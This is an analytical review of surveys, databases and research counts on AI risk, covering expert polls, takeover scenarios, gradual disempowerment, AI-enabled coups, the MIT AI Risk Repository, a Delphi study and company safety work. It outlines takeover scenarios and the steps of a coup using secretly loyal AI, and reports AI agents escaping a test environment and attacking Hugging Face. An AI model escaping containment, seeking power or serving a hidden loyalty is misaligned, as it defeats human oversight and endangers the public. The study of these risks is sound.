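This shows that the answers are compatible, but not that they are reasonable. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so a 5% chance of it amounts to about 400 million expected deaths. Someone who weighed harms this way would have to expect enormous harm from misinformation to rank it higher. Researchers may not quite believe the 5%, or they may worry about what is near, likely and within their power to change, which is a sensible way to choose what to work on.

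AI Impacts' respondents also ranked misinformation well above an AI catastrophe as a concern, even though half of them gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. It came first again in 2024, with 83%. Portfolio reports that the scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe scored 46% and 43%.

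The technology news site Cybernews found both attitudes in a single poll of 103 AI researchers, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% called malicious use the main danger of the next ten years. More than four in ten also saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. With so few respondents, these figures could easily be off by several points.

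The gap between 3% and 46% comes largely from the form of the question. People can call every danger on a list serious, but must leave out the rest if they may name only one. Asking about severity changes the order again. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and placed dangerous AI capabilities and weapons alongside false information among the most severe.

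### The quarrel over wording

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if working on AI gave them special knowledge of its future. They argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and leaves researchers no room to describe the risk in another way. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He complained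 that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague ideas obscure more urgent problems.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this sort of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She says her team tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and asked about extinction in several ways to see whether the wording mattered. Half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. She also thinks people need to hear researchers' guesses even if those guesses are unreliable. Many had assumed that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false.

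Grace's reply is convincing on that last point, but less so on the exact numbers. She mentions an experiment in which people first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She may be right, but it is hard to be confident in a figure that might fall so far when the question is asked in a different format.

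Van Erven's complaint about a smokescreen is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich did so in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or about benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes people worry less about another. But the experiments did not measure effects on research budgets or parliamentary time, which are limited in a way that worry may not be.

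### The quarrel over who answered

Grace criticizes the UCL survey in turn. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her 2023 survey, and says its team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. She also says the team did not report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each, sent many reminders, and described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress.

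The comparison of response rates is somewhat unfair because Grace's 15% includes everyone who answered any question. The matching figure for UCL is 7.6%. AI Impacts' rate fell to about 10% in 2024. More than four-fifths of the people invited to each survey did not take part, and nobody knows what most of them think.

Critics suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to fill in a survey about its future. To check this, Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer was also 5%. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to join a survey because of it, so this is good evidence that the result was not produced by people who already feared AI.

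But the same check also gives a reason to doubt the 5% figure. People who had at most chatted about the subject a few times gave the same median as everyone else. Although those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, it isn't clear that many respondents based their estimates on any reasoning or evidence.

The surveys also differ in whom they invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The UCL team recruited more broadly, including social scientists but also people who merely use AI in some other field. Neither sample has many people from the leading AI companies, who see new systems first. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' explanation that these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it recruits.

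Journalists often fill that gap with interviews, which have a selection problem of their own. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, as Palisade acknowledges. Interviews like these are a good way to learn why some insiders are afraid, but not to estimate how common that fear is.

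### What other surveys add about the public

Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center put similar questions to American adults and to 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap resembles the one between the UCL researchers and British adults. Pew also found that both groups wanted more regulation, despite the experts' greater optimism. The two groups disagreed about jobs.

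The public is gloomier about AI than experts are, even though it seems to expect less progress. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project that compares the two groups, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. Many people seem to dislike even the fairly modest changes they expect from AI.

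Averages also hide people who see both great risks and great benefits. In a study published in 2025, Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% of the scientists fell into this ambivalent group, about twice the share among the public, and only 20.6% were simply positive. A quarter of the public was sceptical about AI, compared with a tenth of the scientists. So experts who tell Pew that AI will be good for the country often also think it is dangerous.

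Philipp Brauner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic experts to rate 71 AI scenarios, ranging from medicine to warfare, on how likely, risky and useful they were. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. When judging whether a scenario was good or bad overall, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts only about a third as much. Two people could therefore agree about what might go wrong and still disagree about whether to go ahead, and more information about the harms would not settle the disagreement.

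### What opinions are evidence of

Surveys are the right tool for finding out what people think deserves attention. They show, for instance, that most researchers don't consider existential risk their chief worry but don't dismiss it either. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. No view on the speed of progress over the next five years had majority support, with 34% preferring faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

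Surveys can also point to neglected harms. If almost nobody volunteers a worry but many people pick it from a list, they may recognize it as serious but seldom think about it. Reduced contact between people is a possible example. It was the researchers' fourth choice on the British list, but it had no category of its own among the UCL team's 51.

O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on risks that already clearly concern the public, rather than speculate about future ones. This is sensible in a democracy, where people ought to have a say in which dangers their government deals with. But it assumes that the public's concerns include the dangers that matter most. Misinformation came first among AI Impacts' scenarios and third in UCL's open question, which shows that it worries many researchers. Opinion surveys can't establish whether it has done more damage than other harms.

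Researchers' forecasts also shift by more than 50 years depending on how the question is worded, which is direct evidence that they are unreliable. In 2023 AI Impacts asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

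Closer agreement would not prove the respondents right either. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and their answers clustered tightly around 10%. He thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls of experts. Experts also read the same papers and news stories as each other, so some of their agreement may have a similar cause.

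The surveys are also getting old, since both teams had finished asking questions by the end of 2024. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI's AI agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Some researchers who answered before then might now give a different main worry.

Most of the answers also don't identify a harm in advance, if that means giving a warning specific enough to act on. One respondent to the UCL survey wrote only "Large-scale political manipulation". The respondent named a harm but didn't say who would manipulate whom, or how, so someone who wanted to prevent it would not know where to start. The UCL team asked only for a worry, though, and many of the people who wrote a few words could probably have said much more.

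## Expert lists of AI risks and what they leave unnamed

Specialists in AI risk have had more time to think about the subject than the researchers who typed a single worry into the UCL survey, and they have written dozens of lists of what could go wrong. Any of these lists might omit something serious. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett tried to find out how much was missing by asking specialists how likely a catastrophe was to come from something not on their list.

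### Five scenarios and "other"

They sent their survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 answered. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the explanation. The rest of the probability went to a residual category, "other scenarios". In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett say they chose these five because people had discussed them most:

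- Superintelligence: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world.
- Influence-seeking AI: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence over the future.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
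- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe with nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons.
- Misuse: somebody deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other" was 20%.

The medians were similar, but individual respondents disagreed a lot. Almost every respondent (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, while every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had low confidence, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

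Almost all the scenarios on the list had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, apart from the superintelligence scenario, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in a 2014 book. That scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, but 69% of respondents said they now thought it less likely than when they entered the field.

Some respondents who chose "other" described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up, and people had explored the rest in less detail than the five scenarios on the list.

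### What the 20% measures

Experts attributed a fifth of AI's existential danger to scenarios that were not on the survey's list. Some respondents wrote in the scenarios they had in mind, so this share does not consist only of dangers nobody had thought of. Most of the scenarios they described were also missing from the published literature, but at least a few were explicitly variations on the three AI takeover scenarios that the survey included.

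The definition of a catastrophe also pushed some answers into "other". Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. It also includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented had someone built it. Neither fits the five scenarios well. One respondent later recalled not knowing whether to include cases like the nuclear war, and the researchers agreed that they should have made this clear.

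The result also depends on the number of options. Someone with no idea what would happen might divide the probability equally among the six options and give "other" about 17%. The actual median was only slightly higher, though the mean was 25%. If the survey had listed ten scenarios, "other" would probably have received less, even though respondents would have known just as much about AI.

The 20% is also conditional, because respondents had to assume an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, and assigns 20% of that to "other", puts the chance of a catastrophe from outside the list at 2%.

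The survey shows that specialists had ideas about AI catastrophe that they had not published, though it doesn't measure unknown risks. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett recommended writing up and examining more scenarios. By 2025 others had done this for two dangers that had no separate entry on the list.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes their reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

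1. Economies, states and cultures need people's labour, thinking and consent in order to function.
2. This need gives ordinary people power, because they can stop working, buy from someone else or vote a government out.
3. AI gradually takes over what people used to contribute.
4. These checks then weaken, since a strike can't hurt a company that has no workers.

A company that replaces its accountants with software wants to save money, and a ministry that automates its benefits office wants shorter queues. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but if enough organizations make similar ones, people may have little left to bargain with, even if nobody intended that result.

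Parts of this were already familiar. People also slowly lose influence in the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasted a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Kulveit and colleagues gave a clearer account of why a slow catastrophe might happen. Better alignment would help in the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, where AI systems pursue the wrong goals, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

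The argument is weakest on voting. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many democracies court their votes, so people can keep political power after the economy no longer depends on their labour. But pensioners live in states that still depend on younger people to pay taxes, staff the police and serve in the army. Nobody has seen what happens to elections when a government depends on almost nobody, so it's hard to say how reassuring the example of pensioners should be.

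### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is also about people becoming unnecessary, but in this case a small group takes advantage of it on purpose. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs a great many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI could remove this obstacle in the following way:

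1. AI systems become good enough to do the work of soldiers, officials, hackers and strategists.
2. A head of state, military commander or company executive gains control of such systems. They might deploy systems that openly obey them alone, have a secret loyalty built in during training, or keep the most capable systems for themselves.
3. They use the systems to plan the coup and carry it out.
4. Few people are in a position to stop it by refusing to take part.

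The 2020 list included misuse, which was broad enough to cover a coup, and worries about dictators with obedient machines are much older. But "misuse" is too general for a defence ministry to act on. By 2025, the steps of such a coup had been described in enough detail for a ministry to test whether its AI systems would obey an illegal order from the president, and for legislators to ask who has access to a company's best models.

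Respondents may have written in either of these ideas in 2020, but readers can't check because Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only a shortened version of their results.

### Seventy-four lists in one database

The largest attempt to combine all the lists is the AI Risk Repository, a public database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built the database, and an updated version of the paper from March 2026 describes what the database now contains.

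They searched academic databases in April 2024, followed references from one document to another and asked experts for suggestions, which gave them 17,288 records. They used software to help find the relevant ones and stopped screening after 7,945, when more reading seemed unlikely to turn up anything useful. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts have since recommended more than a hundred others, and the team has accepted 31 of those, bringing the total to 74.

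The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents. To sort them, they took an existing set of risk categories and repeatedly revised it to fit the risks. The result has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains. About 13% of the entries still didn't fit because they were too vague or weren't really risks. One entry from an older list, for example, was just "Governance - Regulation".

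The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. More than three-quarters of the documents discuss AI system failures and social or economic harm. Only 7% discuss risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and two documents (3%) discuss whether people might mistreat AI systems that can suffer.

The average list of AI risks is no more complete than it was when the repository first came out, though the longest lists now cover more. At the time, Slattery said that the average framework mentioned 34% of what were then 23 subdomains, or about eight, according to *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024). The most comprehensive framework covered 70%, or about 16.

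A short list may suit its purpose, but a government or company could treat it as complete. Slattery told MIT's computer science and AI laboratory that he worried decision-makers would do this unwittingly and develop "collective blind spots".

### More than twice the risks, one more heading

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository listed just over 700 risks (Paris Peace Forum, *MIT AI Risk Repository*, 2025). The total has since more than doubled. An update in December 2025 alone added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). Yet the number of subdomains has risen only from 23 to 24.

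The headings are broad. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers both someone who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot and someone who trusts it in a medical emergency. Another heading covers humiliating sexual images, plagiarism and financial fraud. If a researcher found an entirely new kind of harm, the team could file it under an existing heading. So the fact that a thousand extra entries needed only one extra heading doesn't necessarily mean experts have found nearly every kind of harm.

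Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups, for example, would fit under the repository's headings for loss of human agency and centralization of power. The repository would have the same number of headings even if no one had worked out how either could happen.

The rules for including documents also delay the addition of new risks. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English and, because they wanted broad classifications, documents about a single category of risk. A paper that describes one new danger in detail doesn't qualify, so the danger enters the database only after somebody puts it on a longer list. That makes sense for a catalogue of lists, but the repository therefore shows established risks and may miss those that a single specialist has recently noticed.

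Stable headings are therefore weak evidence that the lists are complete. Overlap between the lists would be better evidence if the experts had worked independently, but they read and cite each other. Methods for estimating how many risks are missing also have to account for this lack of independence.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The repository records whether anybody has named a risk, but not how likely or serious it is. To fill this gap, several of the same researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

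The experts gave their ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October the researchers showed them charts of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous comments, and let them change their ratings. They repeated this in November. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. This let them express doubt, for instance by giving 60 points to "substantial" and 10 to "catastrophic". The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

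| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Less than $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
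| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

The experts rated each risk under two assumptions. One was "business as usual", in which organizations and governments take no new measures against AI risks. Under that assumption, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for power centralization.

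Assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The estimate for competition between AI developers fell from nearly 17% to 7%, so experts apparently thought reasonable policies could reduce that risk a lot. The researchers point out that the drop may instead reflect that risks with high ratings had further to fall. They also didn't define the policies, so experts may have imagined very different ones.

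The eighteen risks estimated at 10% or more are not independent, and in a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers warned against combining the probabilities. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%.

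"Catastrophic" also covers events of very different severity. A loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, is bad but far less serious than a million deaths. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They concede that experts may have concentrated on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify. Someone who expects AI-assisted crime to cost $100 billion over five years could therefore have given a high probability of catastrophe without expecting many deaths.

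### Harms that did not fit the scale

Experts rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, so a specialist in cyberattacks didn't have to guess about discrimination. But people who specialize in a danger probably take it more seriously than others do, as the researchers acknowledge. The restriction also left some risks with few raters. The ratings for lack of transparency came from 163 self-declared experts, while those for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, came from 34.

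One question, open to all the experts, asked them to choose the three risks that concerned them most. They agreed little: even the top choice, weapons and cyberattacks, received only 26.8%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if everyone had chosen at random.

Overreliance on AI came 8th among these concerns but 20th in severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests this may be because people are struck by dangers outside their own field, or because they care about something the severity scale doesn't capture.

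The scale makes the second explanation plausible. Its ten areas of harm are physical injury, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy. None of them covers loneliness, delusion or a damaged relationship. An expert who thought chatbots would leave millions of people isolated would have had trouble rating that harm on the scale, unless the isolation ended in something like injury or death. The low severity rank of overreliance is therefore poor evidence that it matters less, though the gaps in the scale don't prove that it deserved a higher rating.

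Harm to AI systems themselves fitted the ten areas even worse, because none of them allowed for an AI system as a victim. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column, but several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. One thought the risk almost certainly amounted to nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, people might at once cause far more suffering than all factory farming in history. A rating between 1 and 5 can't express that opinion. The researchers left this risk out of their charts and asked readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant.

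The researchers also say that severity thresholds may be easier to imagine for attacks than for gradual social change. Gradual disempowerment might kill nobody, and company profits could rise while it happened. The researchers discuss it in two sentences, but experts could not rate it separately. The study also doesn't include a probability for "other". Experts could mention further dangers in their comments, but the results rank only the 24 already named in the repository.

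### Forecasts of harm from AI by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked some similar questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its respondents included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers.

Experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

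Another question was about a much larger catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of the people alive (over 800 million) die within five years. Experts put the chance that AI causes this by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it has by then matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before hundreds of millions of people died, while others were less confident. If the optimists are right, warnings about the larger catastrophe may help prevent it.

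The institute also asked experts about the loss of democracy. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and experts thought there was roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. The institute uses an existing index of democracy, so anyone will be able to check the answer in 2040. It would be much harder to check whether power had become "centralized".

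### Why the numbers differ

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Some of the main results from the three groups look inconsistent at first:

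| Who answered | What would have to happen | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, business as usual | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, rapid progress | 2100 | 10% (median) |
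| Summit attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median) |

Much of the variation arises because the estimates are for different events. AI could far more easily cause 50 deaths than 800 million. The summit figure can be consistent with the 10% above it, even though extinction is worse than losing a tenth of humanity, because it also covers permanent disempowerment, which can happen without anybody dying. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and one didn't count outcomes where human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

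The difference in events doesn't fully explain the difference in estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happens by 2050, experts see a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives about 16%. This figure is rough because it combines two medians, but it is lower than the 21.5% that Delphi experts gave to dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. One would expect the Delphi estimate to be much lower, since its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

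The form of the questions probably accounts for some of this. The institute asked about a single event, while the Delphi experts rated all the harm over five years, which could build up from many small losses. They could also count harm to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. The Delphi experts were also rating their own specialities, and the researchers cite evidence that such experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The researchers describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for up to a tenfold difference.

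Selection matters most at the summit, because people who attend a meeting on existential security have usually already decided that the danger is large enough to work on. The summit's organizers acknowledged this, and critics of the survey added that even some well-known groups within AI safety were poorly represented. AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question about AI in December 2024 and got a median answer of 10%.

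The summit survey is more useful as a record of how specialists' priorities have changed. In 2020 misuse was one scenario among five, and takeover by misaligned AI dominated the discussion. By 2026, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted people working on existential risk to put more effort into preventing humans from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards wanting less effort on misaligned AI.

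One critic objected that this result partly reflected memos attendees had received before the meeting, in which prominent people argued for the change. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, but did not have full data to show it. The survey is good evidence that specialists now know about AI-enabled coups and take them seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely a coup is, since many respondents had probably heard the same arguments from the same people.

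## What safety research and company safety frameworks cover

Studying a risk takes months, far longer than naming one, so counts of published papers show which of the many listed dangers researchers have taken up. Companies have also published safety frameworks, which describe the catastrophic risks they look for and what they will do about them, and outsiders have scored these frameworks. Both kinds of evidence suggest that AI developers put most of their effort into a few dangers they already know how to test for.

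### What three leading companies published

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, searched for technical papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found 80 papers and sorted them into 11 approaches (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*).

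Fifty of the 80 papers belonged to just two approaches. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. Another 10 were about making models behave well on unusual inputs, and 9 were about testing them for dangerous capabilities.

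That left 11 papers for the other seven approaches. Only three were about whether AI systems seek power. None dealt specifically with the dangers of several AI systems interacting, or with containing a model that might be working against its developer.

Delaney and colleagues identified three little-researched approaches that they did not expect companies to gain much more reason to pursue: studying the safety of interacting systems, designing systems that are safe from the start (for example, with mathematical proofs of how they will behave), and creating small examples of deceptive models on which to test safety methods. They thought all three might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics stepped in.

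### A wider count that included universities

Delaney and colleagues left out research on systems already in use, so their count could not have included a paper on lonely chatbot users, for example. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered a broader range of research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help class 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories, from alignment to privacy.

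Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias. The companies published less than half as much on generative AI as the universities, but their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. The companies' choice of topics therefore affects the whole field.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where deployed AI could do serious damage. If only some of a paper's authors worked at an institution, the team credited that institution with a fraction of the paper.

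| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together, these areas accounted for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect what happens after release.

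The 4% figure overstates the neglect because it is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues also report the share of papers in each area that counted as safety research, which ranged from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. Those figures imply that roughly one in six safety papers at the 11 institutions touched on one of the eight areas, which is still a small share for a group of subjects that includes medicine and misinformation.

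The counts also depend on the search words. For the row on persuasion and flattery, Strauss and colleagues searched for "persuasion", "addictive", "sycophancy" (a model's habit of agreeing with its user too readily) and "reward-hacking". "Reward-hacking" mostly means that a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it, so fewer than 22 papers concerned a chatbot's influence on people. They say none of these papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, but they may have missed some that did because they did not search for "companion", "loneliness" or "dependence". They did not search for "deepfake" or "unemployment" either, so their count doesn't measure how much research those harms receive.

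### Two fields that rarely discuss each other

A harm can also get little attention because it falls between the fields of AI safety and AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, collected up to July 2025. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an existing collection, to which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added work from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers.

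Ethics researchers write about racial disparities, facial recognition, companies that collect data without consent, software that manages workers, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. They often ask affected people what they want, which safety researchers almost never do.

The distinctive subjects of safety research include catastrophes, AI systems that improve themselves, AI systems that collude, and models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. Only safety researchers try to imagine the world after AGI arrives.

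AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, secrecy about training data, malicious use and weak governance, though often for different reasons. When developers let anyone download a model, for example, ethics researchers tend to ask who is liable for the harm it does, while safety researchers tend to ask how people could misuse it. Both groups also look for ways to find out what people value and make AI systems act accordingly, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think may be the most striking overlap.

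Yet they class 95.4% of the papers as showing "disengagement" from the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mention both sets of concerns without really combining them, 59 connect them, and 32 attack the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field. Some ethics researchers argue, for instance, that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that the systems in use often lack.

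The 95.4% shows how specialized the two fields are, but it is weak evidence of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but they put a paper in that group whenever it contained little about the other field. Someone writing about errors in face recognition may have had no reason to mention runaway AI. An AI model also did the first round of scoring. The researchers initially agreed with its scores only moderately, and agreement improved partly because they changed their own scores after reading its explanations.

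Some problems seem to be missed because they involve both AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to cases in which one safeguard undermines another. For example, methods for making a language model less abusive can also bias it against marginalized groups. Ethics researchers are more likely to notice this bias than the safety researchers who tend to work on these methods.

Emotional dependence on chatbots may be another case. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "emotional over-reliance" among the risks they drew from ethics papers, and sycophancy among those from safety papers. If sycophancy makes people dependent, someone who reads only one of these literatures could learn about the harm or a likely cause of it without connecting the two.

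Every count shows little attention to harm from many AI systems acting together. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it, and Strauss and colleagues say that research on the safety of AI agents is notably absent from their sample. Only six of the 163 papers that engage with the other field discuss such harm, and the expert lists in MIT's risk repository seldom mention it. These counts cover different institutions and use different categories, so they probably did not all miss a large body of work.

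### How companies score on looking for unknown risks

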